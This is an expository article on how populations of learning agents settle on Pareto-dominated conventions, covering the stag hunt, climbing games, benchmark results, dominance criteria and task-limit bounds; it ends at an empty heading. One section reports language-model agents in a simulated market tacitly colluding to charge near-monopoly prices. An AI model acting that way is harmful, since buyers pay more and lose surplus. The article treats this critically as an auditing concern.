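# Detecting Pareto-dominated conventions in populations of learning agents before deployment

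## Games, conventions and how learning agents settle on one

When several agents learn in the same environment, the right action for each depends on what the others do. A driver has no reason to prefer the left or the right side of the road until she knows which side other drivers use. She then has a strong reason to use the same side, and the arrangement holds even where nobody enforces it. Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour a convention when a population has settled on it and any member who departs from it alone does worse.

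A population can settle on a convention that meets this definition even when another would leave every member better off. No member can fix this alone, because whoever switches first does worse. Economists call the inferior convention Pareto-dominated. Groups of artificial agents that learn together regularly settle on such conventions, and a game with two players and two actions can show how.

### The stag hunt

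Game theory describes a situation by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff that each receives for every combination of actions. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose whether to go after a stag or a hare, each without knowing the other's choice. It takes two to bring down a stag. One hunter can catch a hare alone, though two who both go after hares get in each other's way. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use these payoffs, with the row hunter's number first:

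| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns 4 and hunting hare earns 3. If the partner hunts hare, hunting stag earns nothing and hunting hare earns 2. The best reply, the action that earns most against the other player's action, is therefore always to match it. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is making a best reply to the others. The stag hunt has one Nash equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. Both are strict, meaning that a hunter who switches alone earns less. In a third equilibrium, each hunter picks stag with probability 2/3, but the slightest drift in either direction would carry a population away from it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), like much of the field, uses "equilibrium selection" for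 the problem of which equilibrium a group of learners will reach.

Suppose a hunter's partner goes for the stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then earns her 4*p* on average, while hunting hare earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Stag is the better choice only if 4*p* exceeds *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above 2/3. A hunter who thinks her partner 60 per cent likely to cooperate should therefore still hunt hare.

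John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two properties that can favour an equilibrium. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does. In this game it is stag, which gives each player 4, while hare gives each 2. In a symmetric game of this size, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to a partner equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. Comparing the losses from deviating alone gives the same result, since a hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 2 by leaving the hare equilibrium. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but by 1995 Harsanyi had adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead.

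### From a small disadvantage to a settled habit

Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn by trial and error, rather than by reasoning about what rational players would choose. An agent follows a policy, a rule that selects its actions based on what it has observed, and receives rewards, the field's term for payoffs. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of such algorithms, do this in small steps, each in the direction that increases expected reward. In self-play, the partner is another learner, often a copy of the same agent, so each agent is adapting to a partner whose policy keeps changing.

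At the start of training, policies are close to random. Designers often add a bonus for random behaviour as well, to make agents explore, and as Christianos and colleagues point out, this bonus often dominates the early updates. So each agent's first lesson comes from a partner that hunts stag about half the time, and against that partner hare earns half a point more. Both agents shift a little towards hare. The next lesson then comes from a partner that hunts stag less often than before:

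| Partner's probability of hunting stag | Stag earns | Hare earns | Advantage of hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As the probability of hunting stag falls, the agents have a stronger reason to lower it further, until both hunt hare every time. Each update raises an agent's expected reward given what its partner is doing at that moment. Yet two agents that always hunt hare earn 2 each, slightly less than the 2.25 they would average by choosing at random.

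The same arithmetic applies to a larger population whose members meet in random pairs, with the share of stag hunters in place of *p*. While that share is below two thirds, each agent does better by hunting hare, so the share shrinks. Once everyone hunts hare, an agent that switches to stag gets 0 instead of 2 and quickly learns to switch back.

If both agents had begun above 2/3, the same feedback would have carried them to stag, so the starting point matters a great deal. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary policy gradient in a stag hunt from a grid of 441 combinations of starting probabilities. It reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27 per cent of them. Earlier theory had established that policy gradient converges once it is near a stable equilibrium, but not which equilibrium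 the agents will come near.

### Shared rewards do not remove the problem

In the stag hunt, agents have separate payoffs, and a hare hunter benefits when its partner wastes the day on a stag. But learning agents can also settle on a Pareto-dominated convention when they all receive the same reward and have no conflict of interest. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in 1998 with two games that researchers still use.

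In the penalty game, two agents each choose one of three actions, A, B or C. Both earn 10 if one picks A and the other picks C, and both earn 2 if they both pick B. If both pick A, or both pick C, each receives a penalty *k* ≤ 0. Every other combination earns nothing. Against a partner who picks at random, A and C each earn (10 + *k*)/3 on average, while B earns 2/3. With no penalty, A and C therefore earn far more on average than B. When *k* is below −8, B earns more on average, but pairing A with C still gives the best joint result and is still an equilibrium.

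The climbing game has a more treacherous layout. Each cell shows the reward that both agents receive:

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, the row agent's average rewards are about −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. The column agent also does best with C. If both start with C, they each receive 5. The column agent can then raise the shared reward to 6 by switching to B, after which the row agent can raise it to 7 by doing the same. Neither agent can improve the reward further alone. To reach 11, both must switch to A at once, and if only one switches, both receive −30.

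Under shared rewards, this failure is called relative overgeneralisation, a term Christianos and colleagues trace to a 2004 thesis by Paul Wiegand. An agent judges an action by its average result over everything its partners currently do, including their random experiments. It can therefore prefer an action that is tolerable with any partner to one that is excellent with the right partner but ruinous with the wrong one. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as adapting "too cautiously" to noisy partners, and discusses a long line of remedies that make agents discount bad experiences.

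### What the standard algorithms did

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest test on these games. It covered nine algorithms that were then standard. Some trained each agent as if it were alone, some used a shared estimate of how good the agents' joint situation was during training, and some learned to split the team's value into individual shares. An episode lasted 25 rounds, so perfect play in the penalty game scored 250.

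With no penalty, all nine algorithms scored 250 or slightly less. With penalties of −25, −50, −75 and −100, all nine scored 50 or slightly less, even at their best point in training. That is 2 a round, the reward when both agents pick B. In the climbing game, where perfect play was worth 275, the nine averages lay between 170 and 195. Settling on the reward of 7 gives 175, so where an average was higher, some runs must have found the reward of 11.

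Those results come from agents that shared one neural network. The results varied more when each agent had its own. At a penalty of −25, four of the nine algorithms averaged about 90 or 130 over five runs, which is possible only if some runs reached the good equilibrium. Two others averaged 50, but with a very wide margin of error. An average of 50 could come from five runs that all settled on B, or from one run at 250 and four at zero, so a mean score is poor evidence of which equilibrium the agents are in.

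Christianos and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with newer settings and got a better result in one of the games. At the harshest penalty, the policy-gradient algorithms MAPPO and MAA2C had previously averaged 50, but now they reached the best equilibrium. This may be because the later experiments began with a strong bonus for random behaviour and gradually removed it. Neither algorithm reached the payoff of 11 in the climbing game, with either two or three agents.

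The same paper also tests the algorithms on all 21 structurally different two-by-two games in which both players rank the same outcome first. Fifteen have only one equilibrium, and every algorithm solved those. MAA2C and a simple independent learner did not consistently solve three of the other six, and those three all resemble the stag hunt. In two of the three, the safe and ambitious actions earn the same against a random partner, so chance events early in training could lead a run to either equilibrium.

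### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these games. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game as a test on the grounds that many algorithms either fail to stabilise at the optimum or get stuck at safer equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes both games and warns that naive exploration in the climbing game easily leads to a suboptimal equilibrium. In larger environments, *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take the non-cooperative option as long as it is available.

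Newer theory helps explain why more training does not solve the problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a stag hunt with somewhat different payoffs but the same threshold of 2/3. If agents keep making occasional random choices, they end up spending almost all their time at hare as those choices become rarer, so game theorists call hare stochastically stable. Garrido-Merchán argues that more data, a larger network or a better learning rate would not change this, because the optimisation has not failed. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) gives a similar account of another family of learning rules, under which the risk-dominant outcome may prevail because of what an agent loses when its partner deviates.

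Risk dominance does not explain every case, however. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents share a reward of 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Action *a* is also risk-dominant, since against a partner who chooses each action half the time it earns 1 on average, while *b* earns 0.5. Gradient learning still goes to the worse equilibrium whenever both agents begin with a probability below 1/3 of choosing *a*. A single controller that chose both actions would escape that equilibrium, and the paper concludes that learners with separate policies have no general guarantee of reaching the best result.

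Agents that learn together do not inevitably settle on a bad convention. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three learning methods reached the stag equilibrium in all 30 of their runs, while the rest did so inconsistently. The payoffs there were more favourable to stag, with 5 for a shared stag, which lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Under a rule in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), agents experiment more when they are doing badly, and a pair plays stag most of the time. The outcome depends on the payoffs, the learning rule and the starting point, and a developer cannot assume that all three are favourable.

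Anyone can read the better equilibrium of a matrix game off its payoff table, but real environments have no such table. Christianos and colleagues trained two agents on a grid where they had to lift a piece of food at the same moment. Each agent earned 1 for a success and received a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt. Only the researchers' own method and a variant of it scored significantly above zero, which is also what agents earn if they never try. Never trying is a best reply to a partner that never tries. In a version with three agents, MAPPO finished at about 0.6, which might have seemed a decent score if the researchers had not known that 1 was attainable.

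A developer whose newly trained agents get a disappointing score usually doesn't know whether a better convention exists. The agents may have settled on a Pareto-dominated convention, like hunting hare in a stag hunt, or they may already be earning as much as any agents could, given what they can observe and tell one another. The score is the same in both cases, but retraining can lead to a better convention only in the first.

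## What it means for a convention to be Pareto-dominated

To check whether a better convention exists, a developer has to define "better" and decide which alternatives count. *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* (Wang and Sandholm, 2003) provides a definition for two-agent games in which each agent has *N* actions and there are *N* strict Nash equilibria, each of which it calls a convention. A convention is Pareto-dominated if another convention gives one agent a higher payoff and the other agent at least the same payoff. The domination is strict if both agents would gain and weak if only one would. A convention that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal. The definition extends to any number of agents, with a convention dominated if another gives at least one agent a higher payoff and no agent a lower one.

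Philosophers sometimes use "convention" more narrowly. David Lewis's 1969 analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), requires that each person who conforms also wants the others to conform. Hare hunters fail that condition because each would rather have a partner who goes for the stag. For learning agents, strict equilibrium is the more useful test because the loss from switching alone keeps them where they are.

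### Splitting a coin

Wang and Sandholm illustrate the definition with two agents who bargain over a coin worth 1. Each can opt out, demand a small share of 0.4, or demand a large share of 0.6. Bargaining costs an agent 0.1. If the two demands fit within the coin, each agent gets what it asked for:

| | Partner opts out | Partner demands small | Partner demands large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opt out** | 0, 0 | 0, −0.1 | 0, −0.1 |
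| **Demand small** | −0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| **Demand large** | −0.1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | −0.1, −0.1 |

The game has three conventions. In one, both agents opt out, and an agent that turned up to bargain alone would lose 0.1. In the other two, one agent demands large and the other small, and they differ only in which agent gets the large share. In both, either agent would lose by changing its demand. Two small demands are not a convention, because either agent could demand more and get 0.5.

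Opting out is strictly dominated, since both agents earn more under either split. Neither split dominates the other, because moving between them lowers one agent's payoff by 0.2. Both splits are Pareto-optimal, even though an observer may think a lasting 0.5 to 0.3 split is unfair.

Measured payoffs contain noise, so Wang and Sandholm also give an approximate version. A convention is ε-Pareto-optimal if no other convention raises both agents' payoffs by more than ε. With ε at 0.1, opting out fails the test, because either split gives each agent at least 0.3 more. With ε at 0.3, it passes. If every estimated payoff is within ε of the truth, the difference between two of them can be off by up to 2ε, so Wang and Sandholm's learning algorithm guarantees a margin of 2ε.

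The approximate version misses some dominated conventions. Suppose agents have settled on a convention that gives them rewards of 3 and 1, and another would give them 3 and 4. The existing convention passes at any ε, even zero, because the first agent gains nothing from the change, although the second would get four times as much. Le and Ta (2025), in *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in a training method that balances several agents' rewards. The method can stop once no change would benefit every agent, even if one could still gain without making any other worse off. An auditor can catch such conventions by looking for an alternative that gives at least one agent a gain larger than the measurement error and gives no agent a measurable loss.

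### Which alternatives count

Wang and Sandholm compare a convention only with other conventions. Christianos and colleagues compare a joint policy with every other joint policy, stable or not, and so does *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. An auditor could also include plans that need a shared signal, such as a coin toss that all the agents can see. Whether a convention counts as Pareto-dominated can depend on which set of alternatives the auditor uses.

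Suppose two agents earn something only if they go to the same meeting place. Meeting at Centre pays them 2 each, North pays the first agent 5 and the second 1, and South pays them 1 and 5. All three are conventions. If the agents have settled on Centre, neither North nor South dominates it, since each would leave one agent with 1 instead of 2. If each agent tosses its own coin to choose between North and South, they miss each other half the time and average 1.5 each, and no other way of mixing their choices independently gives both of them as much as Centre does. But Centre is dominated if the agents can use a shared signal. When both follow the same coin toss to choose between North and South, they always meet and average 3 each, and neither has a reason to ignore the coin, because doing so would risk missing the other.

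In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 1 each if both defect and 3 each if both cooperate, but each agent earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does. Mutual cooperation is therefore a better joint policy but not an equilibrium, and no coin toss would give either agent a reason to cooperate.

| What the agents do | Compared with other equilibria | Compared with any joint policy, without a signal | Compared with stable plans that use a signal |
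|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | Dominated | Dominated | Dominated |
| Both defect | Not dominated | Dominated | Not dominated |
| Both go to Centre | Not dominated | Not dominated | Dominated |

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, measure how far apart these reference points can be. They use a game that the economist Robert Aumann devised:

| | Partner: left | Partner: right |
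|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The highest total in any Nash equilibrium is 6, at up and left or at down and right. Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells with non-zero payoffs, with equal probability, and tells each agent only its own action. An agent told "up" knows its partner was told "left", so it does best to obey. An agent told "down" knows its partner is equally likely to have been told either action, so it expects 2.5 from either of its own actions and has no reason to disobey. The total averages 20/3, or about 6.7. Somebody who could dictate both actions would choose down and left, for a total of 8, but the first agent would switch to up if it were free to.

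In games with two agents, two actions each and no negative payoffs, a signal can raise the best total payoff in equilibrium by at most a third. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that this limit disappears if one agent has a third action or a third agent joins. An auditor who assumes a signal that the deployed agents will lack could therefore set the standard far too high. Garrido-Merchán describes the signal as a random seed that every policy reads before acting, so the policies can no longer run independently.

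A test for Pareto optimality can easily assume a signal by accident. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2012) counted a result as Pareto-optimal if it lay close to the outer edge of the region formed by all weighted averages of a game's payoffs. Agents can reach some points in that region only by coordinating their randomising, which requires a signal. A pair at Centre would fail this test, even though they could do no better without a signal.

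The other equilibria matter most to a developer deciding whether to retrain, along with signal-based plans if the deployed agents will share a signal. Agents are unlikely to stay at a better outcome if one of them can gain by leaving it.

### Four problems that look similar

Agents that have failed to coordinate at all also earn little. In this game, two agents want to meet but prefer different restaurants:

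| | Partner: Luigi's | Partner: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each agent goes to its own favourite, both earn nothing. Either could gain by giving way, so this outcome is not a convention and can't be a dominated one. The agents might also choose at random, and if each picks its favourite with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. But they go to different places with probability 5/9 and average only 2/3 each, less than either would earn at its second choice. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent in this game could be earning either 0.67 or 2 when an algorithm has converged to a Nash equilibrium. The random equilibrium isn't strict, so it is not a convention either.

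In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, following US practice, and another by moving left, following Indian practice. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. This was a coordination failure because the two models needed a common rule. It hardly mattered which rule, since either works well among drivers who share it.

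In a social dilemma the agents do settle on an equilibrium, but it is the only one available. Garrido-Merchán gives the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is a convention, and no other convention dominates it. Retraining in the same game would bring the agents back to it, so the developer has to change the game. One way is to let the same agents meet repeatedly and remember past moves. Both can then play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. If another round follows with probability *d*, defecting once earns more only when 5 exceeds 3 + 3*d*. Cooperation is therefore stable if *d* is at least 2/3, since permanent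 defection also earns less in that case. Mutual defection is then Pareto-dominated in the repeated game, because mutual cooperation is stable and better for both agents.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier when agents' interests partly diverge. The term therefore covers both hare hunting in a stag hunt and mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although better training could fix only the hare hunting.

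A population can also make an arbitrary choice among conventions that are equally good. If the two agents looking for a restaurant had no favourites, their payoffs would be:

| | Partner: Luigi's | Partner: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Experiments on language-model populations often use games in which no convention is Pareto-dominated. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), pairs of simulated agents choose between two words and score only when they match, so neither word is better than the other and both conventions are Pareto-optimal. Populations may still settle on one convention more often. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that this happened even when the individual agents began without a bias. An auditor who sees nearly every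 run end at the same word learns something about the agents, but not whether another word would give them a higher score.

The last case is a fixed habit. Suppose two agents exchange messages in an old format although both could use a better one:

| | Partner: old format | Partner: new format |
|---|---|---|
| **Old format** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **New format** | 3, 2 | 4, 4 |

Two agents that keep to the old format earn 2 each, and both would prefer to earn 4, much as in the stag hunt. But here an agent that switches alone earns 3 instead of 2. An agent that keeps to the old format therefore has a regret of 1, which is the amount it could have gained by acting differently while its partner carried on as before. Regret is zero in a convention, so the old format is a habit rather than a convention, and ordinary training with enough exploration should end it.

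Behaviour that persists out of habit can look like an equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market, and the pairs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers froze each seller's rule and calculated the best possible reply to it, they found that in all but one pair at least one seller could gain by deviating. The average gain was 17.5 per cent. Most pairs had looked like equilibria in a simpler test, because in 92 per cent of them a seller that cut its price for one period and then went back to its old rule lost money. The high prices had lasted because the algorithms had stopped trying anything else. Some language models may be just as rigid. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026)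 found that in two of its models, no committed minority of any size tested could overturn an established convention.

### When one agent would lose

Pareto dominance requires that no agent be worse off, a condition that becomes harder to meet as a population grows. Suppose a convention gives each of 1,000 agents a payoff of 1, while an alternative would give 999 of them 10 each and the remaining agent 0.9. Switching would raise the total payoff from 1,000 to almost 9,991, but the alternative does not Pareto-dominate the existing convention because one agent would lose 0.1.

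Such cases could be common. If each agent independently had a 99 per cent chance of doing at least as well under the new convention, the chance that nobody loses would be 98 per cent for two agents, 37 per cent for 100 and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Two agents are enough to rule out Pareto dominance if their interests are directly opposed. *A Modular Perspective* notes that every joint policy in a fully competitive game is Pareto-optimal. An auditor who relied on Pareto dominance alone might find almost nothing wrong with any convention that a large and varied population reached. Wang and Sandholm's test would reject even fewer conventions, because it requires every agent to gain more than ε.

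One could instead compare conventions by total or average payoff, which give the same ranking if the number of agents is fixed. Either would identify the loss in the example. Wang and Sandholm worry about procedures that miss a convention in which one agent gives up a little and the other gains a lot.

The choice of criterion matters in practice when agents' interests diverge. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested five learning algorithms on two-by-two games. In games where both players ranked the same outcome first, each algorithm had the same success rate for Pareto optimality, total payoff and fairness, measured as the product of the players' payoffs. In games where the players preferred different outcomes, the algorithms reached a Pareto-optimal result in 76 to 81 per cent of plays. They came within 5 per cent of the highest total payoff in 69 to 72 per cent of plays, and within 5 per cent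 of the best fairness score in 61 to 63 per cent.

Defenders of the Pareto criterion can reply that a total is meaningful only if all the payoffs are on the same scale. Suppose one convention gives two agents payoffs of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. The first has the higher total, by 4 to 3. If the developer had multiplied all of the second agent's rewards by three, that agent's best actions would be the same, but the second convention would have the higher total, by 7 to 6. Developers often choose reward scales for convenience. Pareto dominance doesn't depend on these scales, because it doesn't require comparing one agent's gain with another's loss. Ranking conventions by the product of payoffs also gives the same result after this kind of rescaling, though adding a constant to an agent's rewards can change the ranking.

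A total also doesn't show which agents lose from a change. The tenth of a point in the example may not matter much, but the total would have risen almost as much if the remaining agent had lost everything. Garrido-Merchán lists another criterion, the payoff of the worst-off agent, and by that standard the 1,000 agents should keep their current convention. If agents can transfer payoffs to one another, the conflict between the two criteria is easier to resolve, because the 999 agents that gain could compensate the one that loses and still be far ahead, leaving nobody worse off.

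For interchangeable agents, the average payoff is a sound criterion because it agrees with the Pareto criterion in expectation. If all 1,000 agents are copies of one policy, work for one owner and are equally likely to land in the losing position, each can expect about 9.99 under the new convention and 1 under the old. This argument fails if the losing agent always represents the same customer. When agents act for different people, an auditor should say whether the convention is Pareto-dominated and, if it isn't, report the change in the total along with who would lose and how much.

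### Price collusion and the people outside the game

The criteria so far compare only the agents' payoffs. But a convention can also affect people who have no agent in the population, and price collusion is the clearest example. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language-model agents each run a competing firm in a simulated market. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly could have earned above the competitive level, and markets of four Gemini agents captured 72 per cent.

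Lee calculated prices, profits and the share of buyers who buy nothing at both extremes. The demand formula in the experiment also determines the buyers' surplus, the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay, so it is possible to compare everybody's position:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per firm | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Profit of all four firms | 0.33 | 0.80 |
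| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Firms and buyers together | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If all four charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08, so the high price is not an equilibrium in a single round. When the sellers meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can make it one. An auditor who counted only the sellers' payoffs would then conclude that competitive pricing is Pareto-dominated and would treat a cartel as the better convention to look for.

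Once the auditor includes the buyers' payoffs, competitive pricing is no longer dominated, because buyers would lose 0.66 from a switch to monopoly pricing. Monopoly pricing isn't dominated by competitive pricing either, since sellers would lose from switching back. The Pareto criterion therefore doesn't rank the two. If a unit of profit counts the same as a unit of buyers' surplus, competitive pricing has the higher total, 1.35 compared with 1.16.

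Buyers lose just as much whether or not the high price is an equilibrium. The pricing algorithms that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied had a habit rather than a convention, and buyers still paid too much. Simple pricing methods can reach high prices even without threats or punishment, according to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026).

The law does not settle whose interests an audit should include. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), current legal theory concentrates on explicit agreements, so firms that arrive at the same prices without one may be acting legally, though a regulator could still step in to protect consumers. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, which it calls the "boundary problem", among the open challenges in preventing collusion. An auditor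 cannot tell the two apart from the agents' payoffs alone, because colluding sellers and hunters who learn to cooperate on a stag both earn more by working together. Before measuring anything, the auditor has to list everyone the agents' behaviour affects and decide how to count the gains and losses of people who have no agent of their own.

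## Task limits: the best that any policies could achieve

To tell whether a low payoff comes from a bad convention or a hard task, a developer needs some idea of the task limit, which is the highest payoff any joint policy could achieve given the environment and what each agent can observe and communicate.

### Splitting a shortfall

Suppose two robots collect parcels in a warehouse. (The numbers here are invented.) In each round a parcel arrives at bay A or bay B with equal probability, and the robots get it only if both go to the correct bay, because neither can lift it alone. The conveyor breaks down in one round out of five, and then they collect nothing. Each robot has a sensor that points to the correct bay 80 per cent of the time. The sensors err independently, and the robots cannot communicate.

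Over 1,000 rounds, the robots lose 200 parcels to breakdowns, which leaves 800. If each robot follows its own sensor, both reach the correct bay in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the remaining rounds and collect 512 parcels. No other pair of policies does better, so 512 is the task limit.

Training might instead teach both robots always to go to bay A, where they collect 400 parcels. This is a convention. If one robot began to follow its sensor while the other kept going to bay A, they would collect only 320. Finally, suppose each robot still goes to bay B by mistake in one round out of 40. Their score is then about 380, which is 620 short of the parcels on offer:

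| Source of the shortfall | Parcels lost | What could recover them |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of the task | 1,000 − 800 = 200 | A more reliable conveyor |
| Limited observation | 800 − 512 = 288 | Better sensors or a radio link |
| Convention | 512 − 400 = 112 | Retraining both robots to follow their sensors |
| Incomplete learning | 400 − 380 = 20 | Training that removes the remaining mistakes |

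In general, let *I* be the ideal score, *F* the best score possible for a controller that sees everything, *L* the task limit, *C* what the convention would earn if the agents carried it out perfectly, and *A* the actual score. Then:

*I* − *A* = (*I* − *F*) + (*F* − *L*) + (*L* − *C*) + (*C* − *A*)

The sum always balances, because the terms in the middle cancel. The trouble is that a developer usually knows only *I* and *A*.

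Regret helps separate the last two terms. If either robot has any regret, the robots have not finished learning. Once both have zero regret, any remaining loss that a different joint policy would avoid is due to the convention.

This split works best when all the agents receive the same reward. A joint policy that reaches the task limit is then automatically an equilibrium, since no agent can raise a payoff that is already as high as it can be. When agents have separate payoffs, the policy with the highest total may be unstable, as mutual cooperation is in the prisoner's dilemma. The sum then needs another term for incentives, running from the highest total of any joint policy to the highest total in any equilibrium. (The price of anarchy, a related measure, compares the best total with the worst equilibrium.)

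### Why the exact limit is usually out of reach

The robots face a small decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is the standard model of a team whose members share a reward but cannot observe the full state or one another's observations (*The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, 2026). Economists began studying such problems in the 1950s under the name "team theory".

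A Dec-POMDP specifies the agents, the possible states of the environment, each agent's actions and observations, and the probability of each starting state. At every step, each agent chooses an action. The current state and the joint action determine the team's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may be noisy. An agent's policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations it might have received. The task limit is the highest expected total reward that any joint policy can achieve.

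The number of joint policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. In a standard test problem called DecTiger, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step an agent can open either door or listen for the tiger, and it hears one of two sounds. Over three steps, an agent needs an action for each of seven possible histories (one at the start, two after the first sound and four after the second). With three possible actions for each history, an agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million joint policies. Over six steps, each agent has 63 histories, and the pair has about 10⁶⁰ joint policies.

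Good algorithms can rule out most of these without checking them, but no algorithm can do so efficiently in every case. Solving a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and these provably have no efficient algorithm. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) notes that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can solve every case.

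Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, point out that finding a policy guaranteed to be within a given distance of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. Many researchers therefore aim lower. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), for example, looks for a locally optimal policy that a computer can find in a reasonable time. Such a policy may still lie well below the task limit, just as hunting hare does in a stag hunt. (Finding a good equilibrium is a hard problem in its own right.)

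### Bounds from easier problems

A developer who cannot calculate the task limit may still be able to find an upper bound on it. The usual method is relaxation, which means removing one of the agents' restrictions and solving the resulting easier problem. The agents could ignore the extra freedom, so the best score in the easier problem is at least as high as in the real one.

The simplest relaxation replaces the agents with one controller that sees the true state and chooses every action. A stricter version gives the controller only the agents' pooled observations. In the warehouse, a controller that sees the parcel collects all 800 that the conveyor can handle. A controller that has only the two sensor readings follows them when they agree and guesses when they disagree. Both readings are correct in 64 per cent of rounds and they disagree in 32 per cent. Half of the guesses are right, so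 the controller is right in 64 + 16 = 80 per cent of rounds and collects 640 parcels.

Both figures are well above the true limit of 512. The gap becomes more misleading if the sensors are right only 70 per cent of the time:

| | Sensors 80% accurate | Sensors 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the parcel | 800 | 800 |
| One controller with both sensor readings | 640 | 560 |
| Two robots that each follow their own sensor | 512 | 392 |
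| Two robots that always go to bay A | 400 | 400 |

With the poorer sensors, always going to bay A is the best the robots can do. They would still fall 160 parcels short of the pooled bound, but a developer would be wrong to blame the convention. Their behaviour and score would be the same as those of the robots with better sensors, whose convention does leave them 112 parcels below the best they could achieve.

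An upper bound can therefore show only that a convention is good. If the robots had scored 630 against a bound of 640, no other convention could have gained them more than 10 parcels. To show that a convention is bad, the developer needs an actual policy that scores higher.

A radio link could add up to 128 parcels for robots with the better sensors, raising their limit from 512 to 640. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest using bounds on what agents can achieve without communication to guide investment in communication equipment.

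### How far the bounds are from real policies

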